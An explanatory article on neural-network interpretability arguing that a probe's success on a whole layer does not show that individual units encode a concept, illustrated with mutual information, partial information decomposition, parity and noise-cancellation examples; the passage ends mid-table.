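# Why predicting a concept from hidden units does not show that single units encode it

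## Hidden units, probes and the disputed inference

Probing is used to find out what information a neural network holds about its inputs. A researcher feeds a trained network texts or images that people have labelled, records the numbers its hidden units produce, and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from those numbers. A concept here is any labelled property of the inputs, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a film review is positive. Probes often succeed, and researchers then tend to write that units of the network "encode" the concept. Readers easily take this to mean that one could point at a single unit and say what it stands for, which a probe's success does not establish.

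### Units and layers

A neural network's hidden layers are the layers between its input and output. Each consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a fixed weight, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation on that input. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example in which the incoming numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 computes 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The nonlinear function here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.666. The layer's other two units have activations of 1.57 and 0. Together the three activations form the vector h = (0.67, 1.57, 0.00), and each unit's activation is one coordinate of that vector.

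In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, h could be one of several vectors. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention blocks move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on each token's vector separately. They project it into a larger space, often four times as wide, apply a nonlinearity and project the result back into the stream. The coordinates of the larger space are the MLP neurons. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) explains that each neuron has a fixed output vector, and its activation sets how much of that vector is added to the stream.

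Researchers define "neuron" differently. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use the word for any single dimension of any component's output, so a layer of BERT-base, a language model from 2018, has 768 neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, use it only for the hidden units of MLP blocks.

The nonlinearity in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons form a privileged basis, meaning that their axes are built into the computation. The residual stream has no such step. One could rotate its axes, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, even though each coordinate would now hold a mixture of the old ones. In theory, then, no single coordinate of the stream needs to mean anything in particular. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah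 (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that the coordinates do have some special significance after training. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that normalises each dimension separately.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of coordinates can matter. They looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that would reproduce the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. The set was about a hundred times smaller when they chose from MLP activations than when they chose from the MLP block's outputs, which are projected back into the residual stream's coordinates.

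### Probes, baselines and control tasks

The simplest probe is linear. It computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and predicts the concept when the total is above zero. The researcher trains w and b on one set of labelled examples, leaving the network unchanged, and scores the probe on a separate set. Other probes are small neural networks with one or two hidden layers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network under study, so a figure such as 87.8 per cent cannot be interpreted without something to compare it with.

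One way to judge a probe's accuracy is to compare it with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) reports that its probe's accuracy, averaged over the grammatical attributes of Latin words, was slightly over 65 per cent. Always giving the most common answer was right 65 per cent of the time, and the paper's estimate of the information the probe had recovered was roughly zero.

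A probe's accuracy can also be compared with its accuracy on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained linear probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that predates the transformers now in use. The probe reached 96.6 per cent accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on a version whose context-processing layers had random weights. Accuracy alone would suggest that training had added almost nothing about parts of speech to that layer.

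Hewitt and Liang suspected that a probe's accuracy came partly from the probe's own learning rather than from the hidden units. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can memorise the answer. Their control task measures this ability. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and assigned it to every occurrence of the word, whatever its context. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

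| Probe and representation | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Probe with one hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes score almost the same on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also distinguishes the trained and untrained networks, which had looked alike. The linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the trained layer relied far less on word identity.

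Control tasks rest on the doubtful assumption that random labels cannot already be present in the representation. If the label depends only on the word, any layer that preserves the word's identity also preserves the random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other comparisons had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity therefore does not settle whether a probe learned the labels itself or read them from the representation, and a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also treats the question as open.

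Researchers have since adapted the idea to settings where labels do not attach to words, a case Belinkov had flagged as unclear. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control on AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

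These checks all test whether the information came from the layer or from somewhere else, such as the probe or the position. Passing them all does not show how the layer divides that information among its units.

### Local and distributed representation

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic account of two extreme ways a network can represent entities. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

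Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, give the letters of a text stored in 8-bit ASCII code as an example of the second kind. Capital C is 01000011, and no single bit stands for C. The last bit is 1 for C, but it is also 1 for A, E, G and nine other capitals, so it only narrows the 26 candidates to 13, and no other bit leaves fewer. All eight bits together show whether a capital letter is C, but someone who sees only one bit should answer "no" every time, just like someone who sees none.

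The same code is local for letter case. Lower-case c is 01100011, which differs from the capital only in the third bit, and the same bit distinguishes the two cases of every letter in the English alphabet. A linear probe on the eight bits could identify both C and lower case perfectly, but the two scores of 100 per cent would not show that case is encoded in a single bit while C takes five. Whether a code is local or distributed therefore depends on the concept as well as the code, and the same layer can be local for one concept and distributed for another.

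Hinton and colleagues show that spreading a concept across many units can be efficient. Suppose n on-off units must record the position of a point in a space of k dimensions, and each unit switches on when the point lies within a distance r of that unit's centre. As the point moves along a line, the pattern of active units changes each time it crosses the edge of a unit's zone. The number of crossings, and with it the accuracy of the code, is proportional to n·r^(k−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the whole code 32 times more accurate, even though each unit becomes less precise. The scheme breaks down when many points are present at once and their zones overlap. Networks may also hold more concepts than they have units, which is known as superposition.

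### From the layer to the unit

With these terms in place, the inference that researchers often draw from a successful probe has three steps.

1. A probe predicts concept C from the layer's vector h.
2. So the layer carries information about C.
3. So particular units in the layer encode C, each on its own.

Inferring 2 from 1 is sound when the probe beats suitable baselines and the controls rule out memorisation. Even then, step 2 is a modest claim. Belinkov stresses that the probe is trained separately from the network it examines, and that the probe's success does not show whether the network uses the information.

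Inferring step 3 from step 2 commits the fallacy of division, because step 2 is about a set of units taken together and step 3 is about each unit alone. Similarly, a committee may reach a decision that no member could have made alone. Step 3 may still be true, as it is for case in ASCII, but inferring it requires a further premise about how the layer arranges its information, which the probe does not provide.

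Rotating a layer's axes changes its coordinates but not the accuracy a linear probe can achieve. If R is the rotation, then w·h = (Rw)·(Rh), so a probe with weights Rw makes exactly the same predictions from the rotated vector as the old probe made from the original. Accuracy alone therefore cannot single out one coordinate over another. This also holds for MLP neurons. The network's nonlinearity makes their axes privileged, but a linear probe's accuracy does not reflect that.

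In 2020, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues distinguished extrinsic probing, which tests whether a concept is predictable from a representation, from intrinsic probing, which also identifies which dimensions hold the concept and how. Across 36 languages, they found that on average 35 of 768 dimensions were enough to recover a reasonable amount of the information about a grammatical attribute. For English tense in BERT, two dimensions largely separated past from present. These results narrow the search considerably, but they still concern sets of dimensions. Whether each dimension in a set contributes independently remains to be shown, and "independently" has several senses, so a dimension may be independent in one sense but not another.

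The converse error is to conclude that a layer lacks C because no single unit predicts C. Hinton and colleagues give a small counterexample. Eight strings can be made from w or l, then i or e, then g or r, and only *wig* and *leg* are words. The last letter is informative by itself, because no string ending in r is a word. The first letter is useless by itself, because one in four strings is a word whether the string begins with w or l. The same holds for i and e. But when the last letter is g, the first two letters together determine whether the string is a word. Someone who discarded a unit for w because it had no relation to being a word by itself would lose one of the two letters needed to decide.

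Practical limits make this mistake tempting. Testing each unit in a 768-unit layer separately takes 768 tests, but the layer has about 10^231 subsets of units, and without prior knowledge any of them might be the one that matters. Reing and colleagues call the general problem intractable for this reason. Many methods therefore match individual neurons with concepts across a large collection of text, and Sajjad and colleagues note that such methods fail to model groups of neurons that work together.

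Both errors cause problems for anyone who wants to monitor or edit a concept inside a model. Monitoring a model's internals has become more pressing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less to catch by monitoring its text. An engineer who trains a good probe on a whole layer and then watches only one of its units may lose much of what made the probe good. Editing has the same problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so switching off the one neuron most associated with a fact will usually leave the fact in place. Single neurons can still be useful. In *Returning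 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons that the researchers had selected for the purpose usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

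## What it can mean for units to encode a concept independently

Units can encode a concept independently in several senses, most of which concern how much information the units carry about it. The standard measure is mutual information, which applies to a single unit, a pair or a whole layer.

### Mutual information

The mutual information between an activation and a concept is the amount by which seeing the activation reduces uncertainty about the concept. Information theorists measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. For a concept C whose values c have probabilities p(c), the entropy is

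H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

A concept that is present in half of all inputs has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A rarer concept has less, because "absent" is usually the right guess. If H(C|h_i) is the average uncertainty that remains after one sees the activation of unit i, the mutual information is

I(h_i;C) = H(C) − H(C|h_i).

The mutual information I(h_i;C) is zero when the activation and the concept are statistically independent, and it equals H(C) when the activation determines the concept. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) point out in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* that mutual information detects relationships of any shape, whereas correlation detects roughly linear ones. Replacing h_i with the vector h gives I(h;C), the information that all the units together carry about the concept.

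A unit can also carry information about a concept without improving a probe's accuracy. Suppose all 26 capital letters are equally common and a probe must decide whether a letter is C. "Not C" is the best guess whatever the last bit of the letter's ASCII code is. Yet the answer has an entropy of 0.235 bits, and the last bit carries about 0.040 bits of information about it. Similarly, a probe that called every plural noun singular and every singular noun plural would have an accuracy of zero, but its answers would carry full information about grammatical number.

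No probe can extract more than I(h;C), the information that the hidden units h carry about the concept C, because processing a signal cannot add information. A successful probe therefore puts a lower limit on I(h;C), but not on the information in any single unit. For example, suppose unit 1 is 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones, which are equally common, and unit 2 is 0 or 1 at random. Unit 1 carries 1 bit about grammatical number and unit 2 carries none. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units whose activations are proportional to h₁ − h₂ and h₁ + h₂. The difference shows whether the noun is plural when it is 1 or −1, but not when it is 0, which happens half the time. The first new unit therefore carries half a bit, and by the same reasoning so does the second. Together they still carry 1 bit.

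### Five senses of "independently"

For two units and a concept C, "independently" could mean any of the following:

1. Informative alone: I(h_i;C) is above zero for each unit.
2. Independent activations: across all inputs, one unit's activation is no help in predicting the other's. In symbols, p(h₁,h₂) = p(h₁)p(h₂), or I(h₁;h₂) = 0.
3. Independent given the concept: the same is true among inputs that share a value of C, so that p(h₁,h₂|c) = p(h₁|c)p(h₂|c).
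4. Additive information: I(h;C) = I(h₁;C) + I(h₂;C).
5. Independent effects: when one unit's activation changes, the resulting change in the network's output does not depend on the other unit's activation.

Unlike the other kinds of independence, independent effects depend on what later layers compute. Suppose two units are both on for plural nouns and both off for singular ones. A later layer might take the average of the two activations or the larger of them. The two methods give the same result on every ordinary input. But switching off one unit while the network reads a plural noun halves the average and leaves the maximum unchanged. Activations and labels recorded on ordinary inputs therefore cannot distinguish the two networks, no matter how many are collected. Liardi and colleagues point out more generally that different mechanisms can produce equivalent probability distributions.

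Neuroscientists who study groups of brain cells distinguish independent activations, independence given the concept, and additive information. One of their examples, with two on-off units, shows how much these can differ. The concept is present in half of all inputs. When it is absent, both units are off. When it is present, each unit is on half the time. Each unit therefore carries 0.311 bits of information about the concept, but this description doesn't specify how the two units' activations are related when the concept is present.

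| When the concept is present | Each unit alone (bits) | Both units (bits) | I(h₁;h₂) | I(h₁;h₂\|C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is on or off regardless of the other | 0.311 | 0.549 | 0.074 | 0 |
| Exactly one is on | 0.311 | 1.000 | 0.123 | 0.5 |
| Both are on or both are off | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.5 |

A researcher who examined the units one at a time would get the same results in all three cases. Yet in one case the two units together always determine whether the concept is present, and in another the second unit adds no information to the first. The units in the top row are independent given the concept, but their activations are not independent overall, because when one unit is off, the concept is probably absent, so the other is probably off too. Their combined information about the concept, 0.549, is also less than twice the 0.311 that each provides alone.

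A single identity links these quantities:

I(h;C) − I(h₁;C) − I(h₂;C) = I(h₁;h₂|C) − I(h₁;h₂).

The left side, which we call the balance, is positive when the pair carries more information about the concept than its two units' separate contributions added together, and negative when it carries less. The right side shows that information adds up whenever the activations are independent both overall and given the concept. But information can also add up when neither condition holds. The rotated units above carry half a bit each and 1 bit together, so their balance is zero. Each unit also gives 1 bit about the other, because the difference h₁ − h₂ is 0 exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 or 2. Given the noun's number, each still gives 1 bit about the other, so the two terms on the right side cancel.

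Published claims to have found an interpretable neuron in an artificial network may rest on the first sense alone. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for neurons that respond to a single concept in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it four prediction tasks from emergency medicine and treated diagnostic codes as the concepts. They estimated the mutual information between each code and each of the 2,304 neurons (192 coordinates in each of 12 layers). For each code, they then ranked the neurons and turned the ranks into scores, with the top neuron scoring highest. A neuron's selectivity for a code (not the probe selectivity of Hewitt and Liang) was that code's share of the neuron's total score.

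Most neurons were not notably selective. The clearest exception was a last-layer neuron in the task of predicting transfer to intensive care, which had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations (p = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ after correction for the number of tests). For hospital admission, the highest selectivity was 0.62, for transport accidents, which was also statistically significant. The highest selectivities for the other two tasks were not. Because the scores are based on ranks, a neuron can score highest for a code while carrying very little information about it. The method also scores each neuron separately, so the scores would be the same whether other neurons repeated that neuron's information or were needed to complete it.

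### Copy, XOR and AND

Three small cases cover most of what can happen with two on-off units. In the copy case, the concept is present half the time, and both units are on exactly when it is present. In the XOR ("exclusive or") and AND cases, each unit is on half the time, regardless of whether the other is on. The concept is present when exactly one unit is on in the XOR case, and when both are on in the AND case.

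| Case | Each unit alone (bits) | Both units (bits) | Balance | I(h₁;h₂) | I(h₁;h₂\|C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.811 | +0.189 | 0 | 0.189 |

In the copy case, either unit alone determines the concept, so the second adds nothing. With XOR, the concept is equally likely to be present or absent whether a given unit is on or off. Neither unit is therefore informative alone, although their activations are independent and together they determine the concept.

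AND falls between these extremes. The concept is present in a quarter of inputs, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. Each unit is off half the time, and the concept is then certain to be absent. When the unit is on, the concept is equally likely to be present or absent, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty after seeing one unit is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits, and the unit supplies 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information. Two such units would supply 0.623 bits if their information added up, but the pair supplies 0.811, which is 0.189 more. Testing whether each unit is informative alone would not reveal this difference, because both units would pass.

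Neuroscientists have disagreed about what a positive balance means for reading a concept from the units. Consider a concept with three equally common values, A, B and C, and two units with three levels of activation. For A, the units are at levels 2 and 3, in either order. For B they are at 1 and 3, and for C at 1 and 2. Either unit alone always leaves two possible values, so it carries log₂3 − 1 = 0.585 bits. The pair together leaves only one, so it carries 1.585 bits, for a balance of +0.415. Someone who wrongly assumes that the units are independent given the concept will expect some combinations that never occur, such as both units at level 2, but will still decode every real input correctly. For example, if the units are at levels 2 and 3, the first level rules out B and the second rules out C, which leaves A.

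The same assumption fails with XOR, where it leaves the reader with even odds on every input. One group of neuroscientists concluded that the balance does not measure whether a reader must know how the units vary together. They proposed measuring the average divergence between the reader's probabilities and the true ones, which is 0 in the three-value case and 1 bit for XOR. Their critics replied that the pair in the three-value case still gives much more information than the two units do separately, and that the proposed measure can exceed the total information the units carry. The measure is best treated as an upper limit on the information the reader loses. The two sides disagree largely about which question to ask. A probe that adds up evidence from separate units may predict the concept well even when no single unit determines it, so it can succeed when the balance is large and positive.

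### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The balance can be near zero even when the units do not make separate contributions. Suppose the concept is a noun's number and gender together, with four equally common values. Unit 1 has activation 2a + x and unit 2 has activation 2a + y, where a is 1 for plurals and 0 for singulars, and x is 0 or 1 at random. For masculine nouns y equals x, and for feminine nouns it equals 1 − x. Each unit alone provides 1 bit about number and nothing about gender, while the two together provide 2 bits, covering both. The joint information equals the sum of the separate amounts, even though the units duplicate each other on number and gender is available only by comparing them.

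Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate what the balance runs together, known as partial information decomposition. For two units it divides I(h;C) into four parts. Redundant information, R, is available from either unit. Unique information, U₁ or U₂, is available from one unit and not the other. Synergistic information, S, is available only from both together. The parts satisfy three identities:

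- I(h₁;C) = R + U₁
- I(h₂;C) = R + U₂
- I(h;C) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Subtracting the first two from the third shows that the balance equals S − R. It is therefore positive when synergy exceeds redundancy and negative when redundancy exceeds synergy, but the smaller of the two can still be large. In the example of number and gender, R and S are both 1 bit, so the balance is zero. Williams and Beer give another example in which each is half a bit.

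Interaction information, a widely used extension of the balance, can be even less informative when there are three units. Williams and Beer compare three units that are all copies of the concept with three random units whose parity gives the concept, meaning that the concept is present when an odd number of them are on. Interaction information is +1 bit in both cases, even though the copies are purely redundant and the parity units are purely synergistic.

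### Why measures of redundancy disagree

The three identities contain four unknown parts, so mutual information alone does not determine them. Solving for them requires defining one part separately, usually redundancy. Williams and Beer define redundancy by finding how much information each unit gives about each value of the concept, keeping the smaller amount for each value, and averaging over the values. In the AND case, the two units give equal amounts about each value, so all 0.311 bits in each are redundant. Neither unit has unique information, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergistic. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) reports the same division.

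*Quantifying unique information* (2013) also gets 0.311 bits, but with a different argument. Roughly, a unit has unique information only if seeing it would be more useful for some decision than seeing the other unit. The two AND units have the same statistical relationship to the concept, so no such decision exists.

Other definitions of redundancy give different answers. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) compares several, including one based on third variables that add nothing about the concept once either unit is known. The redundancy is the most information about the concept that such a variable can carry. For AND, this is 0.123 bits, carried by a variable that is on when at least one unit is on. A stricter definition counts only information that can be computed exactly from each unit alone. Since the AND units vary independently, no such information exists,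 and the redundancy is zero. Under either definition, the identities then determine the other parts.

| Definition of redundancy | Redundant (bits) | Unique to each unit (bits) | Synergistic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer; *Quantifying unique information* | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third variable that adds nothing to either unit | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| Computable from each unit by itself | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |

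The dispute is over whether two equally informative units carry the same information. Suppose a concept is present only when both units are on. If one is off and the other is on, the first unit's state rules out the concept and the second's does not. One could reasonably say that the units contributed differently on that input, or that they are interchangeable because the opposite case occurs equally often.

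These measures can disagree only within limits. As long as the identities hold and no part is negative, redundancy in the AND case must lie between 0 and 0.311 bits, so synergy must lie between 0.189 and 0.5 bits. All the measures must give 1 bit of redundancy in the copy case and 1 bit of synergy in the XOR case. A researcher can therefore often show that some encoding is joint without choosing a measure, although the exact amount will depend on the choice.

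Williams and Beer's measure soon drew criticism for its result in a case where the units seem clearly to encode the concept independently. Two units turn on and off independently, and the concept has four values, one for each combination of on and off. Each unit carries 1 bit about a different part of the answer, and the pair carries 2 bits. As Liardi and colleagues recount, the original measure still gives 1 bit of redundancy, because the units provide equal amounts of information. By the identities, it must then also give 1 bit of synergy. *Quantifying unique information* avoids this result, as do many later proposals.

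Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus among them. Part of the difficulty is mathematical. A measure should meet two basic requirements: the order of the units should not matter, and a single unit's redundancy should equal its mutual information. No measure can meet both and also have all three of the other properties one might want: zero redundancy in the four-value case, non-negative parts with three or more units, and no dependence on how the concept's values are labelled. Some researchers accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation, while others give up one of the remaining conditions.

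The decomposition is also hard to use on a whole layer because the number of parts grows so quickly. Two units give 4 parts, three give 18, and eight give more than 5 × 10²². The count rises this fast because the parts include combinations, such as information available either from unit 1 or from units 2 and 3 together. Researchers can keep the calculation manageable by working with pairs. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* calculates the parts for every pair of brain cells recorded in each session as mice moved through a maze. Pairs tuned to the same additional variable tend to show high redundancy, and pairs with dissimilar tuning tend to show high synergy. But an analysis of pairs can miss encoding that involves more units. For example, if the parity of three random units gives the concept, any two of them carry zero bits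 about it.

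## Units that say little alone and much together

A probe can predict a concept accurately from a whole layer even when every unit in the layer predicts it badly on its own. At least three arrangements produce this result: parity, noise cancellation and pooling. In pooling, each unit contributes a little information of its own. With parity and noise cancellation, most or all of the information lies in how the units' activations are related, so a researcher who examines the units one at a time will miss it.

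### Parity

The XOR pair, in which the concept is present when exactly one of two units is on, is the smallest example of parity. The two units together determine the concept, but a linear probe cannot recover it from them. Such a probe predicts the concept when w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b is above zero, so to be right on every input it would have to meet four conditions:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Concept | Condition |
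|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Absent | b ≤ 0 |
| On | Off | Present | w₁ + b > 0 |
| Off | On | Present | w₂ + b > 0 |
| On | On | Absent | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two conditions for "present" gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two for "absent" gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75 per cent, and ordinary training may do worse. Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, gives weights of zero here and assigns every input a probability of one half.

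A probe with a hidden layer can learn a concept that is present when exactly one of units 1 and 2 is on. A linear probe can learn it too if the layer being probed contains a suitable third unit. For example, if unit 3 is on when units 1 and 2 are both on and off otherwise, then h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. When a linear probe fails on a few units, they may still hold the information in a form that no weighted sum of them can extract.

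The same difficulty arises when researchers choose input variables for a classifier. If they have thousands of candidates, scoring each one separately and dropping the low scorers before training a more elaborate model can discard variables that are useful together. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) constructed a small example in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*. They drew points from four clusters at the corners of a square and gave opposite corners the same label, as in XOR. The two classes overlap completely along either axis, so each variable looks worthless by itself, but a nonlinear classifier that uses both variables can separate the classes easily.

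Guyon, Gunn and colleagues describe a larger test in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*. For a competition that attracted 78 research groups, they built an artificial dataset called Madelon, in which no variable is informative by itself. Of its 500 variables, 480 are decoys with no relation to the label, and entrants had 2,000 labelled examples from which to find the other 20. On Madelon, all the best-ranked groups used a Gaussian kernel, a method that classifies an example by its distance from known examples and can therefore respond to combinations of variables.

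Neuroscientists have found codes with a related structure in the brain. One group analysed 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that had learned to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. After a delay, the monkeys had to either recognise the sequence when they saw it again or recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. There were four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two kinds of test, which made 24 conditions. Many neurons responded to mixtures of these variables. For example, one neuron responded to a particular object when it came first, and responded more strongly when the test was recognition.

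The neuroscientists asked whether a decoder could still tell recognition tests from recall tests if no neuron distinguished them on average. They added noise to each neuron's recorded activity until its average response was the same for both tests, while preserving its differences between individual conditions. Before this change, a decoder that read all the neurons was nearly 100 per cent accurate. Afterwards, its accuracy started at chance but rose above it as the monkeys saw the objects, and rose further when the decoder read more neurons. A decoder could also still identify the objects after the neuroscientists removed the neurons' average preferences for them.

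Two imaginary neurons show how this is possible. One is active for object A in recognition trials and for object B in recall trials. The other is active for A in both. Each neuron is active in half of the recognition trials and half of the recall trials, so neither alone gives any information about the test. Together they identify it, again by parity, since both are active or both are silent in recognition, while only one is active in recall.

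If every neuron has the same average response in recognition and recall, then so does any weighted sum of the neurons, which limits how well a linear decoder can do. The sum cannot be above a threshold in every recognition condition and below it in every recall condition, although it can be on the right side in all conditions but one. The limit of 75 per cent for two XOR units has the same cause. If the neurons responded identically each time a condition recurred, a linear decoder could be right in at most one of the two conditions before any object appears, seven of the eight after the first object, and 23 of the 24 after the second. This increase in the limit may partly explain why the measured accuracy rose during the trial.

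The experiment shows that a population can carry information about a concept that the usual check on a single neuron, comparing its average responses, would miss. It does not establish that the individual neurons were uninformative, because equal averages do not imply zero mutual information. For example, a neuron that fired five times in every recognition trial, and either zero or ten times, equally often, in recall trials, would have equal averages and would still identify the test by itself.

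This part of the code also seems to matter for behaviour. The neuroscientists estimated from the recorded activity how many different yes-or-no classifications of the conditions a linear decoder could carry out. When they simulated larger populations by resampling the recorded neurons, the number reached 2²⁴, the maximum for 24 conditions. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task supported fewer than 2⁸. The number fell sharply on recall trials that the monkeys got wrong, even though a decoder could still identify both objects as accurately as on correct trials. The difference in this number between correct and incorrect trials disappeared when they removed the part of each neuron's response that was not a simple sum of its responses to the separate aspects.

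Most of those neurons were not recorded at the same time, so the result depends on how average responses differed between conditions, not on how neurons varied together within a trial. Kim, Panichello and Moore (2026), in *Condition-Dependent Noise Correlations without Condition-Dependent Spike Counts*, looked for a code in this joint variation. In principle, two neurons could each be equally active whether a cue appeared on the left or the right, but rise and fall together after a left cue and in opposite directions after a right one. The side could then be decoded only from the two neurons together.

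Kim and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons at once from the prefrontal cortex of three macaques, which had to remember which of eight locations had been cued. For each pair of neurons, they rescaled the activity so that each neuron's average and spread were the same for every location, then tested whether the correlation between the two still depended on location. It did in significantly more pairs than expected by chance. This dependence was about as common among neurons whose own activity did not help a decoder identify the location as among neurons whose activity did. Kim and colleagues have not yet measured how much information these changing correlations provide, partly because the number of trials needed to estimate it grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons. Their result shows that correlations between neurons in the brain can vary with location, as a parity code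 requires, but not that any other brain area uses this information.

### Noise cancellation

A probe can decode parity only if it can respond to combinations of units. A probe without this ability can still cancel noise by using one unit to subtract unwanted variation from another.

Suppose a concept is present in half of all inputs, and let c be 1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent. Unit 1 has activation h₁ = c + n and unit 2 has activation h₂ = n, where n is independent of the concept and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The best guess from unit 1 alone, that the concept is present when h₁ is positive, is right 54 per cent of the time, because n is usually larger in magnitude than c. Any guess from unit 2 alone is right 50 per cent of the time. But h₁ − h₂ = c, so a linear probe with weights of 1 and −1 is right every time. Unit 1 carries about 0.007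 bits of information about the concept, unit 2 carries none, and together they carry 1 bit.

In a trained network, n need not be random. Most networks compute the same activations for the same input, so n would stand for some other property that varies between inputs. In a network that processes film reviews, one unit might respond to strong language and very slightly to praise, while another responds to strong language alone. The first unit would look like a poor detector of positive reviews and the second like no detector at all, but subtracting the second unit's activation from the first's would isolate the praise.

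Units 1 and 2 also look like duplicates, because their activations have a correlation of 0.995. A researcher simplifying the layer by deleting near-copies would probably delete one of them and lose the information about the concept. Guyon and Elisseeff warn that very high correlation between two variables does not rule out that they complement each other. They also constructed a case much like this one, in which two classes have identical distributions on one variable but a classifier does better with that variable than without it.

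Cancellation works less well when unit 2 does not match the unwanted variation exactly. If unit 2 also has its own variation with a standard deviation of 1, the best linear probe on the pair is right 84 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 5, accuracy falls to 59 per cent, only a little better than unit 1 alone, although the two activations still have a correlation of 0.89. ReLU units, whose activations cannot be negative, also lower accuracy. Applying ReLU to both units in the original example sets both activations to zero for nearly half of all inputs. A probe that subtracts one unit from the other is then right 77 per cent of the time, unless each unit adds a constant large enough to keep its activation positive.

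Neuroscientists call a neuron "untuned" to a property of a stimulus if its average activity does not depend on that property. They have often left such neurons out when studying how the brain represents the property. In *Untuned but not irrelevant*, Zylberberg used theoretical calculations and recordings from living animals to show that untuned neurons can increase the information a population carries about a stimulus when the activity of its neurons varies together. The effect does not depend on weak tuning that experimenters have failed to detect, and replacing some tuned neurons with untuned ones can make a population more informative.

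A small change to the cancellation example reproduces that last, seemingly paradoxical result. Suppose unit 2 also responds to the concept, so that h₂ = kc + n, plus the small extra variation with a standard deviation of 1. Subtraction now removes part of the signal along with the unwanted variation.

| Response of unit 2 to the concept | Best accuracy from both units (%) |
|---|---|
| Opposite to unit 1 (k = −1) | 98 |
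| None (k = 0) | 84 |
| Half as strong as unit 1 (k = 0.5) | 69 |
| Same as unit 1 (k = 1) | 54 |

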